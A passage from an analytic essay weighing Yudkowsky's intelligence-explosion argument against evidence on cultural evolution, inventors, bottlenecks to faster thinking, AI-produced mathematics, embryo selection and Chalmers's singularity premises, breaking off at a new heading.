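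Real inventions often combine copying and accident with deliberate thought. When guns reached West Greenland, hunters couldn't use them from kayaks, because the kayak veered off course while they took aim. In 1824 a prominent hunter called Jens Reimer tried trailing a line behind his kayak, but this failed. He then fixed a wooden plate to the stern, imitating the rudders on European ships, and this worked badly. Younger hunters copied him anyway. They were embarrassed by their crude versions, so they hid them below the waterline, and discovered that this kept the kayak steady enough to shoot from. Boyd and colleagues tell the story to show how innovations arise through copying and accident. But Reimer also identified a problem, tried two solutions and borrowed an idea from a different kind of boat, which is the sort of reasoning Pinker has in mind.

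Researchers in France tested more directly whether people can improve a technology without understanding it better. They gave students a wheel with four spokes and a movable weight on each, and asked them to make it roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The students worked in chains of five. Each had five tries, and all but the first in each chain could see the previous student's last two settings and results. Across 14 chains, the average speed rose from about 124 metres an hour on the first students' last try to about 146 for the fifth students. The fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154. But when the students were shown ten pairs of wheels and asked which in each pair would win, the first students scored 4.6 on average and the fifth 4.5.

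In another 14 chains, students could also write down a theory for the next student. This made no noticeable difference to how quickly the wheels improved. Most theories were wrong or covered only part of the problem, and they narrowed what the next student tried. For example, students who inherited a theory about keeping the weights close to the axle became better at judging that factor and worse at judging the effect of an unbalanced wheel.

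So technology can improve while understanding stays the same. Intelligence still seems to have helped, because the students didn't try settings at random, and the researchers think the students' sensible intuitions about where to look certainly sped things up. No one got all 25 tries alone, so the experiment doesn't show whether a chain of people does better than one persistent person. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* made a similar comparison using paper planes, and found that chains in which each person learned from one predecessor improved about as much as people who learned by themselves.

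Copying and tinkering work best for technologies where attempts take few resources and show results within minutes or days. Yudkowsky's list runs from agriculture to nuclear weapons, and nuclear weapons were not developed this way. Physicists needed a theory of what would happen before they built one. But many people developed that theory over several generations, so even here accumulation and individual reasoning are hard to separate.

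### Does it take a crowd?

If technology depends on learning from others, a society that loses people, or contact with outsiders, should lose some of its technology. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, applied this idea to Tasmania, which the sea cut off from mainland Australia at the end of the last ice age. He argued that Tasmanians lost valuable skills over the next 8,000 years or so, probably including how to make bone tools, cold-weather clothing, fishing spears and boomerangs.

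In his model, learners try to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most of them fall short, but copying is uneven, so a lucky few end up better than the person they copied, and the next generation copies the best of those. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, restate the result as an equation for Δz, the change in average skill per generation:

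Δz = p[−α + β(ε + ln N)]

Here α is the typical loss when someone copies a skill, β is the spread of results around that loss, and N is the number of people who share the skill. The constant ε is about 0.58, and p is the fraction of the time that learners copy the best person rather than their own parents. Average skill rises only if ln N exceeds α/β − ε. To keep improving, a skill needs a group of about 84 people if the typical loss is five times the spread, and more than 600 if it is seven times the spread. A shrinking society would therefore gradually lose its hard skills while keeping the easy ones.

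Intelligence still has a place in this model, although Henrich's argument is about population. People who learn more accurately have a smaller α. Because N enters only through its logarithm, reducing α/β by one divides the required population by about 2.7. More accurate learning and a larger population can therefore partly substitute for each other.

In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) rejected both the model and the evidence for it. They objected that the link between population and skill disappears if people learn only from their parents, copy at random or follow the majority. Henrich and colleagues agree that nothing accumulates when p is zero, but point out that any value above zero only slows accumulation, and that real foragers seek out great hunters to learn from. Henrich and colleagues' argument seems stronger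 on this point.

Leiden University's *Population size fails to explain the evolution of complex culture* (2016), a summary of the critics' paper, reports that the Tasmanian record is at odds with the model's predictions. The paper-plane study cites a review that reached a similar conclusion, noting that Tasmanians lost simple bone tools but went on to make more complex things such as stone tools, clothes and canoes. Henrich and colleagues left Tasmania for a separate paper and said that little in the theory depends on it. If so, Tasmania shouldn't count as evidence for the theory either.

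The Pacific islands provide more helpful evidence. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd, in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), compared fishing tools from around the time of early European contact and found that islands with smaller populations had simpler ones. They counted each tool's working parts, the science writer Matt Ridley explains in a newspaper column, so a stick for prying clams off a reef scored one and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever scored 16. The sample included only ten groups of islands. But Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013), found the same pattern in 40 farming and herding societies, and Collard is one of the critics of the Tasmania model.

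Other studies by Collard's group found no significant relationship. Henrich and colleagues answer that those studies counted everyone in a census, while the theory is about how many people share information. Their reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute until somebody measures contact between groups. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, found that population plays a much smaller role in the models when complexity is defined differently.

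Better tools may also cause populations to grow, since better fishing tools feed more people. The Polar Inuit population declined while the group lacked kayaks and grew after it got them back. So the correlation in the Pacific doesn't prove that large populations produce better tools, but it does make it risky to infer intelligence from tools, as Kline and Boyd warn. This warning may apply even to Neandertals. *On the antiquity of language* attributes their simpler technology mostly to their smaller numbers, since the modern humans who replaced them in Europe were about ten times as numerous.

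### Brains stood still while technology took off

The dates are also hard to reconcile with the view that differences in intelligence explain differences in technology. Boyd and colleagues place the rapid growth of the human brain within the last 500,000 years, and behaviourally modern humans in Africa by 70,000 years ago. Farming is only about 12,000 years old, and the steam engine about 300. The philosopher Kim Sterelny, in a 2011 abstract on the website Inhabiting the Anthropocene, describes an even earlier "major time-lag" between the first anatomically modern humans and modern behaviour. There is little reason to believe that the people who built the first power stations were vastly more intelligent than cave painters, as they should have been if technology tracked intelligence.

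Yudkowsky calls technology a "side effect" of the last great jump in intelligence, and side effects can take a while to appear. Technology can also accumulate while intelligence stays the same, just as a wall keeps rising even if the bricklayer never speeds up. Pinker gives a reason why the ability to do science could go unused for so long. He thinks that people reason about abstract matters with mental tools that evolved for objects, places and forces, and that they had to develop and teach these new uses over history. On this view, the first modern humans could have learned calculus if someone had taught them.

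A steady accumulation of improvements wouldn't explain why progress sped up, but population growth might. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2009), in *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change*, describe a positive feedback in which better technology supports more people, who make more inventions. They think this roughly fits the last 12,000 years, but they find the period before that, when people already had large brains, a great puzzle. Neither side of the debate has a good explanation for why technology took so long to develop.

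The timing objection therefore does not refute the species reading. But if much the same brains produced both the stone axe and the nuclear reactor, then history mostly shows how technology grows when intelligence stays the same. It provides very little evidence about what happens when intelligence rises slightly, which is what Yudkowsky's argument depends on.

### Who becomes an inventor?

Living people are a better test because they differ in ability but can draw on the same stock of knowledge. In *The Social Origins of Inventors* (2017), Philippe Aghion and colleagues linked Finnish patents to the test scores of male conscripts and to data on their parents. Men with higher scores were more likely to become inventors, and this held even between brothers, who share a family and most of its advantages. Parental income mattered much less once the economists accounted for parents' education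 and the men's own scores.

Alex Bell and colleagues, in *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2019), linked patents to tax records and gave opportunity a larger role. Children with high early maths scores were more likely to become inventors, but children from rich families were still much more likely to do so than poorer children with similar scores. Children whose families moved to an area with many inventors became more likely to invent, and children tended to invent in the same fields as the inventors around them. General talent can't easily explain that last result. A child who grows up near people who design medical devices doesn't gain a special talent for that work, but she may well learn that the job exists.

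The two studies are compatible. Ability seems to raise the chance of inventing, and upbringing affects both how far people develop their ability and whether they use it to invent. Patents are a rough measure of invention, and the studies cover only the narrow range of human ability. They are still the most direct evidence for the differences reading, though they support it much better for individuals than for whole societies or periods.

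### What a machine would inherit

Yudkowsky answered people who bring up charisma by pointing out that it too takes place in the brain, and he could say the same to the cultural theorists about learning from others. Under his broad definition, whatever allows a child to learn kayak-making is part of intelligence, and Herrmann's toddlers were far ahead of the chimpanzees at this kind of learning. Boyd and colleagues would have little reason to object, because they see a sharp break between human cultural learning and that of other apes. But learning from others often doesn't look clever. When an adult opens a puzzle box with some unnecessary steps, children copy those steps too, while chimpanzees mostly skip them.

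Some evidence also suggests that culture needs a minimum of individual ability. According to *Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning*, poorly informed individuals can't sustain reliable social learning as a population, because their neighbours do nothing worth copying. But *The origins of human cumulative culture* argues that advanced human cognition evolved because natural selection favoured the efficient transmission of culture. Both could be true, in which case it makes little sense to ask whether intelligence or culture came first.

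A more important reply is that an AI trained on human writing doesn't have to reinvent human technology from scratch, which Boyd and colleagues argue no individual could do. It starts with much of the knowledge people have accumulated, though it is less clear how much. Franklin's library evidently didn't contain what he needed. In many societies, children learn mainly by watching and practising, and adults rarely explain anything, so a lot of human skill may never have been written down. AI research is a more favourable case because much of its know-how is already in code and papers, and the company running the AI can give it access to the rest.

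An AI can also run in many copies, and software makes Pinker's nonrival good even easier to share. A human teacher takes months to pass on only part of what she knows, whereas a copied file is complete. In Henrich's equation, α would be zero and no skill would disappear. But progress in Henrich's model also depends on variety, because it comes from the few learners who happen to do better than their teacher. A thousand identical copies may achieve little more than one unless they try different things, as a thousand different people naturally do.

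The necessity reading is consistent with all this. So is the species reading, if "intelligence" includes the ability to learn from others and if population size and time also count as causes. But Yudkowsky's loop depends on at least a limited version of the differences reading: with the same knowledge, tools and number of minds, a more capable mind invents more, including when the invention is a better mind. The cases of Franklin, the Polar Inuit and the Pacific islanders can't refute this, because these people had much the same intelligence and differed in almost everything else. The research on inventors modestly supports it, but only for differences as small as those between individual people.

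The cultural niche also suggests a way to speed up technology that Yudkowsky's talk leaves out. If the number of minds matters as much as Henrich thinks, a company could make faster progress by running more copies of a system without making it more intelligent, so long as the copies don't all think alike. This would be the feedback that Richerson and colleagues describe, with computers in place of births.

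## How far can thinking alone speed up technology?

Research on inventors offers modest evidence that a more capable mind invents more. Under Premise 2, it also invents faster. How much faster depends on how much of an inventor's work is thinking, since some of it, such as testing a machine, can't be done by thought alone.

In an extreme example from his 2007 talk, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that thinks enormously faster than a human and solves the protein folding problem, which is to work out a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. The AI emails a DNA sequence to a company, which makes the proteins and ships them back. The proteins assemble themselves into a machine that builds a machine that builds another machine, and "a few days later" the AI has molecular nanotechnology, the ability to build things molecule by molecule.

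### Kelly against "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, criticized a nearly identical story in *Thinkism*, a 2008 post on his blog The Technium. In that version, the AI solves protein folding in a few hours and receives its proteins by courier within two days. Kelly thinks the story confuses intelligence with work. He calls the idea that smart enough thinking is all it takes to solve a problem "thinkism."

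He argues that nobody could discover how cells age by reading every paper on the subject, because scientists haven't yet collected enough data. They need experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years, however quickly the experimenter thinks. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations don't avoid the problem, because scientists have to check them against real cells and atoms, and those checks take as long as the real processes do.

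Kelly says that "not much" would happen the day after a smarter-than-human AI appeared. This is convincing for the first few days, since laboratories are unlikely to produce major results that quickly. But he also accepts that such an AI would speed up science, perhaps significantly, so his conclusion that readers can relax doesn't follow. A cure that arrived in ten years instead of fifty would still be an enormous change. He suggests that thinking may be only a small part of science but doesn't estimate how small, and most of the dispute depends on that estimate.

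### Five limits on a very capable mind

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. This applies the economic concept of marginal returns, the benefit of adding a bit more of one input while the others stay the same. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei sells AI, so he has a commercial reason to expect a lot from it, but he rejects the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world within seconds or days.

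He lists five things that could hold back even a very capable mind. Processes in the outside world take time, and scientists often have to run experiments one after another because each builds on the last. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where there are plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than we can. Humans impose limits through laws, habits and governments. Some physical laws also look unbreakable. Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip can hold only so many transistors per square centimetre before they become unreliable.

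Some of these limits will last longer than others. Amodei points out that intelligence could find ways around some of them, for example by inventing a test on cells in a dish that replaces a test on live animals, or by helping to build the bigger particle accelerator. Physical laws are permanent, and so is the limit that chaos puts on forecasting, since tiny measurement errors grow until they ruin the forecast. Human limits are the hardest to judge, because a government could lift one tomorrow by changing a rule, but whether it does may have little to do with anyone's intelligence.

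Kelly and Amodei both expect AI to speed up science, but they disagree about how much. Both also say that experiments on cells take time, and both use the particle accelerator as an example.

### The arithmetic of a faster mind

Suppose thinking takes up a share p of a project's time. An AI does that part s times faster, and everything else takes as long as before. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

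1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors.

Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, of which 80 are thinking and 20 are laboratory work. An AI that thinks 100 times faster would finish the thinking in 0.8 weeks and the whole project in 20.8, making it 4.8 times faster. Even an infinitely fast mind would have to wait 20 weeks for the laboratory work, so the project cannot go more than 5 times faster. If thinking takes only 20 of the 100 weeks, which is roughly the situation Kelly has in mind, the limit is 1.25 times.

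However, better thinking can also remove experiments. A scientist who guesses right more often runs fewer failed experiments, and one well-designed experiment may answer a question that would otherwise have taken three. If the AI also halves the laboratory work in the first project, the project takes 10.8 weeks and the speed-up rises to 9.3. In the second project, an AI that made nine tenths of the laboratory work unnecessary would speed up the project about 12 times, whereas an infinitely fast AI that removed no experiments would speed it up less than 1.3 times.

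So in a field with a lot of laboratory work, whether a smarter mind can skip experiments matters much more than how fast it thinks. It's hard to say how many a much smarter mind could skip, because we have never observed such a mind. We can only look for cases where better ideas would have saved people time.

### How much of biology was waiting for an idea?

Amodei thinks there are many such cases in biology, where he used to work. He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the field's progress. Most of these discoveries are tools or techniques, such as gene editing, genome sequencing and mRNA vaccines. He thinks scientists could make them at at least ten times the present rate if there were many more talented, creative researchers.

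He gives several reasons. The same few people often make more than one of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. The projects often had little money, so resources can't have been the main factor. Many discoveries also came years later than they could have. Scientists knew about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

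CRISPR is a weaker example than it looks. The biologists who noticed the sequences in the 1980s didn't know what they were for, and it took laboratory work to find out. A smarter biologist might have suspected the answer sooner, but would still have had to test it. Repeated success is also hard to interpret, because someone who has made one great discovery gets better students, more money and a more patient hearing, all of which help with the next one. Still, CRISPR's role as an immune system that recognises particular stretches of DNA is a fairly strong hint that it could be used to edit genes, and some of the 25 years probably passed because nobody had the right idea.

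Amodei's tenfold increase also differs from the speed-up in the formula, because it is an increase in the number of discoveries scientists make per year, not a reduction in the time one project takes. That number can rise without any discovery arriving sooner, if more projects run at once. He thinks most of these discoveries don't depend on each other, so many copies of an AI could work on them in parallel if there were enough laboratories. In a passage that the website AI for Less Suffering quotes, he expects 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years.

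Parallel work helps much less with Yudkowsky's loop, because its steps come in sequence. The third generation of an interface, for example, has to wait for the people who use the second. The loop's speed therefore depends on how long each step takes.

Amodei expects AI to keep getting smarter quickly, but he thinks factors other than intelligence will eventually limit what it can do. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* replied that nobody can be confident there are no ways to speed up or get around most of his bottlenecks. That's true, but by the formula, a few remaining bottlenecks would be enough to limit progress. For example, the direct way to find out whether a drug is safe to take for ten years takes ten years. With a very good model of the human body, doctors might accept a shorter trial, but they would first need evidence that the model was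 right.

### Weak links and slow adoption

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, applies similar reasoning to the whole economy. Each of us has access to about 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but we aren't 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a human still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones accepts that automating intelligence could raise economic growth above the roughly 2% a year that the United States has averaged for 150 years. But he expects bottlenecks, which he calls weak links, to delay the large gains.

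Jones and Tonetti (2026) model this in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They find that past automation helped mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. In their model, an infinite amount of software would make America only about 2% richer, because software makes up about 2% of the country's output. The speed-up formula gives the same answer when p = 0.02 and s is infinite.

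Jones and Tonetti's forecasts depend heavily on when machines take over the remaining tasks. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites their forecast that output will be 4% higher by 2040. But Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, reports that their fastest scenario has the economy growing by 13% a year by then. He expects at least 30% because he thinks automation will come earlier. Jones and Tonetti call their draft preliminary and warn that the numbers may change. With a range this wide, the model is more useful for showing why weak links matter than for predicting growth.

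The transistor comparison is good evidence about computers that wait for instructions, but weaker evidence about an AI that can decide for itself which matrix to invert, because such an AI would remove the link Jones mentions. He could reply that other links would remain, and he would probably be right for some time, since people would still have to do physical work such as mining copper. He also points out that weak links may make AI more dangerous sooner, because building something requires every link to hold, while an attacker only has to break one.

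The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor stress a different delay in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish the invention of an AI method, the development of products that use it, and adoption, when people change how they work. They argue that adoption can go only as fast as people and institutions change, and that it will be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous, as in hospitals. They cite electricity as a precedent. Factory owners gained little from just replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, and the large gains came decades later, once they had redesigned their factories and reorganised the work.

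The economist Noah Smith gives a different picture on his blog, Noahpinion. He says a technology usually reaches a threshold where adopting it makes economic sense, and then raises productivity very quickly in the places that use it. Electrification is one of his examples too. Both accounts can be true, since a single factory may improve within a year of rebuilding while the country takes forty years to rebuild all its factories.

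Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, is broadly sympathetic to sceptics like Narayanan, but thinks their arguments show at most that others are wrong about the speed and scale of change, not its direction. This seems right. Slow adoption is also a better objection to economic forecasts than to the loop, because an AI company can use its own new system as soon as it works, even if hospitals wait another ten years.

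### What solving protein folding led to

Yudkowsky's scenario has been partly tested, because AI has done most of what its first step requires. In 2020 AlphaFold, a system from the AI company DeepMind, predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them. DeepMind later published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and the work won its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Ordering custom DNA online is also routine.

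Finding one protein's shape in the laboratory could take months or years, but biologists can now look up a good guess in minutes. They use these predictions to interpret experiments and choose drug targets. Related systems, such as DeepMind's AlphaProteo, design new proteins that stick to a chosen target.

But predicting protein shapes has not led to molecular nanotechnology, even after years. One reason is that predicting the shape of a protein is much easier than designing a set of proteins that assemble into a working machine. AlphaFold mostly predicts a single still shape, whereas a machine has to move, and its parts have to come together in a crowded liquid. Similarly, in medicine, knowing the shape of a target helps chemists choose a drug, but they still have to make it, test it on animals and run trials in people. If finding the shape took one year of a ten-year project, removing that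 year would speed up the project by only 11%.

AlphaFold also depended on experiments. DeepMind trained it on well over 100,000 protein structures that scientists had worked out in laboratories over several decades. This supports both Kelly and Amodei on the need for data. But those structures were public, and nobody else had used them so well, so AlphaFold also shows how much a good method can get out of existing data.

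AlphaFold doesn't refute the scenario, because Yudkowsky imagined a general mind that would go on to design the machines itself, which AlphaFold can't do. But he presented protein folding as the problem to solve before a few days of waiting for mail-order proteins, and the hard part turned out to come after folding was solved. A much more capable AI might still design such a machine, but it would then have to test whether the proteins behave as expected, and wait for another delivery if the first batch failed.

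### Mathematics, where there is no laboratory

Mathematicians don't have to wait for physical processes such as cell growth, so p in the formula is close to 1 for mathematics. If intelligence speeds up any field, it should speed up mathematics.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, all produced by a model it had not released (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's paid service (International Business Times, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*). OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, which suggests that the model made notable progress on about one problem in eleven. We can't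 tell how hard the other problems were, because OpenAI hasn't published them.

Some of the results are wrong. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits its own audit with finding the errors, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

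Many of the manuscripts come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. In late November, Infobae reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. Two weeks earlier, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* said that about a third of the results came with formal proofs. The two figures may count different things, but by either one, more than half of the results had no such check. Until people have read the manuscripts, the best summary is probably that of Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors that may be serious.

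Even with a Lean proof, humans still have to check that the code matches the paper. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a $1 million prize problem about the equations of fluid motion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code doesn't correspond to the written proof. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, but not the one in the paper.

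The other question is whether the theorem is the one people wanted, which a computer can't settle even if it confirms every line of the proof. On 26 October OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang-Mills theory, part of the foundations of particle physics, exists in a strict mathematical sense. Peter Woit's *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* objects that the proof establishes only a weak kind of existence, which the rules of the $1 million prize for this problem specifically exclude unless there are further results.

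Checking is therefore a bottleneck in mathematics, but one that intelligence can speed up. OpenAI's model spent about 88 hours on Navier-Stokes, and translating and checking the proof in Lean took another 17, Mint reports. In September Anthropic's systems took 11 days to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, and by November the company could do the same job in 30 hours, about nine times faster, according to Quanta Magazine. A clinical trial can't speed up like this, because faster computing doesn't make a patient's body respond sooner.

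Human understanding is much slower. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had developed with Claude. Two Lean organisations certified it the next day. The formal proof runs to about 17 million lines, and the Fields medallist James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands it (International Business Times, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). This matters less for technology than for mathematicians, who mostly want to know why a thing is true. An engineer can use a theorem without understanding its proof, just as the French students improved their wheels without understanding them.

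Even in mathematics, where thinking alone goes furthest, someone still has to find out whether a result is useful. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists among the October results a method for multiplying matrices with an exponent of at most 9/4. With this method, doubling the width of the matrices multiplies the work by about 4.8, instead of 8 with the method taught in schools. Neural networks spend most of their computing time on matrix multiplication, so a practical method of this kind would speed up AI itself. But earlier methods with low exponents are only faster for matrices far larger than anyone uses, and the new one may have the same drawback.

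### Fast fields and slow ones

More intelligence seems to help most where a mind can check its own ideas quickly and with few resources. Mathematics is the clearest case, and programming is similar as long as a test can show whether the code works. In engineering, the benefit depends on how well people can simulate what they are building. Engineers can use well-known physics to simulate a new bridge, but the inside of a cell is much harder to simulate.

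Returns to intelligence are mixed in biology and medicine. A better idea for a tool could save years of work, and Amodei may be right that many such ideas remain to be found. But using the tool to cure a disease still takes trials, and intelligence can shorten that stage only by making some of them unnecessary. Returns look low where nobody has the data, as in parts of particle physics, and lowest in long-range forecasts of chaotic systems. They also look fairly low where the remaining work is getting millions of people to change their habits, although a very persuasive AI might do better than we expect.

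AI research is probably closer to mathematics than to medicine. Patel, whom Noahpinion quotes, argues that AI research and mathematics both reward persistence and the ability to connect ideas from distant fields, and that in both an AI can check its answers and practise thousands of times. Unlike mathematics, AI research often needs large experiments, which take computing power as well as thought. But these experiments run on computers, so researchers don't have to wait for animals to age, as they do in some medical studies.

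Brain-computer interfaces, Yudkowsky's first example of the loop, would need testing on people, as medicines do. Engineers would have to wait to see whether each version made its users smarter, and watch for harm, before those users could start work on the next version. Faster thinking would shorten the design work but not the waiting. If the loop runs through human brains, each round may take years, even if every generation of designers is much smarter than the last.

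## Does improving intelligence with technology close a loop?

Long division on paper uses technology to help people think better, so a weak form of premise 3 is hard to deny. Premise 4 demands more, because for the loop to matter, a technology must make people or machines noticeably better at producing its next version, and do so fairly soon. Spectacles let an ageing lens grinder keep making spectacles, which is a loop of sorts, but not one likely to transform the world. The proposed routes differ a lot in how much improvement they would bring and how soon.

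### Pens, implants and embryos

Writing and computers improve what people can do with their brains without changing the brains themselves. Early rounds of this loop were slow, with thousands of years between the first writing and the first printing. Rounds are now much quicker because a company can give a new software tool to all its engineers within weeks. The tools also help people build the next ones. No team could lay out the billions of transistors in a modern processor without computers. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, counts a brain in a sophisticated enough environment, an "extended mind", as a possible path to greater-than-human intelligence.

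Brain-computer interfaces would give the brain a faster connection to such tools, or add new parts to the brain itself. So far, implants have mainly restored lost abilities, for example by letting paralysed people move a cursor. They haven't made healthy engineers better at designing implants, so premise 3 hasn't yet been met on this route. If an implant did make its users much smarter, premise 4 would require only that some of them work on implants. Each round of improvement would take years of testing.

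Embryo selection would change the brain from the start. In vitro fertilisation often produces several embryos, and a clinic could test each one's DNA and transfer the embryo with the highest predicted intelligence. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated that choosing the best of two embryos would add about 4 IQ points on average. The best of ten would add about 11.5, the best of 100 about 19 and the best of 1,000 about 24, so each tenfold increase in embryos adds less than the one before. These figures assume that the test's predicted IQs vary between embryos with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. A weaker test that produced half that spread would halve every gain.

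Shulman and Bostrom estimate that choosing the best of ten embryos for five generations could raise IQ by up to 65 points. But clinics could achieve this by repeating the same procedure, without feedback from the children to the technology. The loop closes only if the smarter children grow up to invent better methods of selection, which takes 25 or 30 years. The Finnish data on inventors suggest that such children would be somewhat more likely to invent something, though not necessarily in genetics. A clinic that could grow eggs and sperm from the embryos' own stem cells might fit several generations of selection into a few years, but the resulting children would still have to grow up before they could improve the methods.

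Vinge had high hopes for amplified human minds, but Chalmers suspects that enhancing biological brains would be at best the first stage of an intelligence explosion, because biology limits how fast a brain can work and its architecture may limit what it can understand. Each round of human enhancement would also be slow, so if enhanced humans did start a loop, they would probably use their new abilities to build AI long before the next generation of humans was ready.

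### Three loops through AI

At the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguished three loops that run through AI.

In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, data and other methods used to build and run AI. The main delay is training a new model, which was estimated to take about three months at the time of the source's writing. Improving a model after its main training can take much less time.

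In the chip technology loop, AI would improve the quality of chips by taking over the research and design work of companies such as NVIDIA and TSMC, and the better chips would run better AI. Factories would need many months to adopt the new technology and produce enough chips to matter.

In the chip production loop, robots build more chip factories and do all the work this requires, including mining the raw materials. A new factory takes years to build. This loop doesn't need any single AI to become smarter, because more chips can also run more copies of the same system. Of the three loops, this one is most like the feedback between population and technology that Richerson and colleagues described.

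Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate the software loop first, then chip technology, then chip production. Software work is entirely virtual, and AI companies can observe their own researchers doing it, whereas much of the knowledge of chip design passes from master to apprentice at other companies. Automating chip production would also require robots, which have improved relatively slowly. The researchers very roughly estimate that software could become about a trillion times more efficient before it reached physical limits. Chip technology could add another factor of a million, and chip production a factor of 100,000 using energy captured on Earth.

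They put the chance that a loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50% for software (the fastest loop), 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation. They also consider it very unlikely that AI will go from human level to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days, as some earlier writers imagined, because training takes months and computing power is limited. Training time is a weaker reason than it sounds, because they accept that companies could make and test some improvements within a day.

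### Chalmers, premise by premise

Chalmers gave the argument its most careful form. By "AI" he means a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argues:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
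4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

He allows centuries for "before long" and decades for "soon after". Each line also includes the condition "absent defeaters", meaning anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war or a decision not to. He doesn't count every obstacle as a defeater, because that would make the conclusion nearly trivial.

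Chalmers offers two main arguments for his first premise. If the brain is a machine, people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. And since evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, people who can plan ahead should be able to produce it much faster. He concedes that evolution may have needed enormous luck. The premise needs less defence now than it did in 2010, when he thought nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

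His second premise requires people to build the first AI by an "extendible" method, one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but people can't easily improve it to get more intelligent children. Simulating a brain isn't clearly extendible either, because beyond a certain point a more accurate simulation is just a more accurate copy of the same person. Machine learning is extendible, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. Companies build today's leading systems this way, so this premise also looks stronger than it did.

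The third premise contains the loop. Chalmers imagines a series of systems in which each creates a significantly more intelligent one. This requires his proportionality thesis, that design ability grows in proportion to intelligence. He lists three ways the series could fail. Intelligence may have an upper limit, though it would be surprising if evolution had stopped just short of it. More intelligent systems may not be better designers. Returns may also diminish, so that a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%.

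Chalmers takes diminishing returns most seriously of the three, but he thinks a 10% gain in intelligence would more likely lead to a further gain well above 10%. His example is that the difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to Turing designing a computer while the average person produced nothing important. This isn't very convincing, because several other people were designing computers at around the same time, so without Turing the computer would probably still have been invented, but later. And even if Turing was a far better designer than the people around him, they all faced the same problem, whereas later designers may face harder ones.

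His other reply is better. The thesis only has to hold for one type of system, over enough steps (perhaps a hundred) to reach AI++, so someone can accept it without believing in endless improvement.

Chalmers also states the argument without the word "intelligence". It needs only some ability that makes a system better at creating systems with more of that ability, and he suggests programming as a candidate. A machine that improves only at writing code might therefore still close the loop. But he accepts that other abilities, such as solving social problems, may not improve along with programming, and he calls the strength of such correlations an open question. The comparison of toddlers and apes showed that two groups can differ greatly in one ability and barely in another.

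### "The loop is old"

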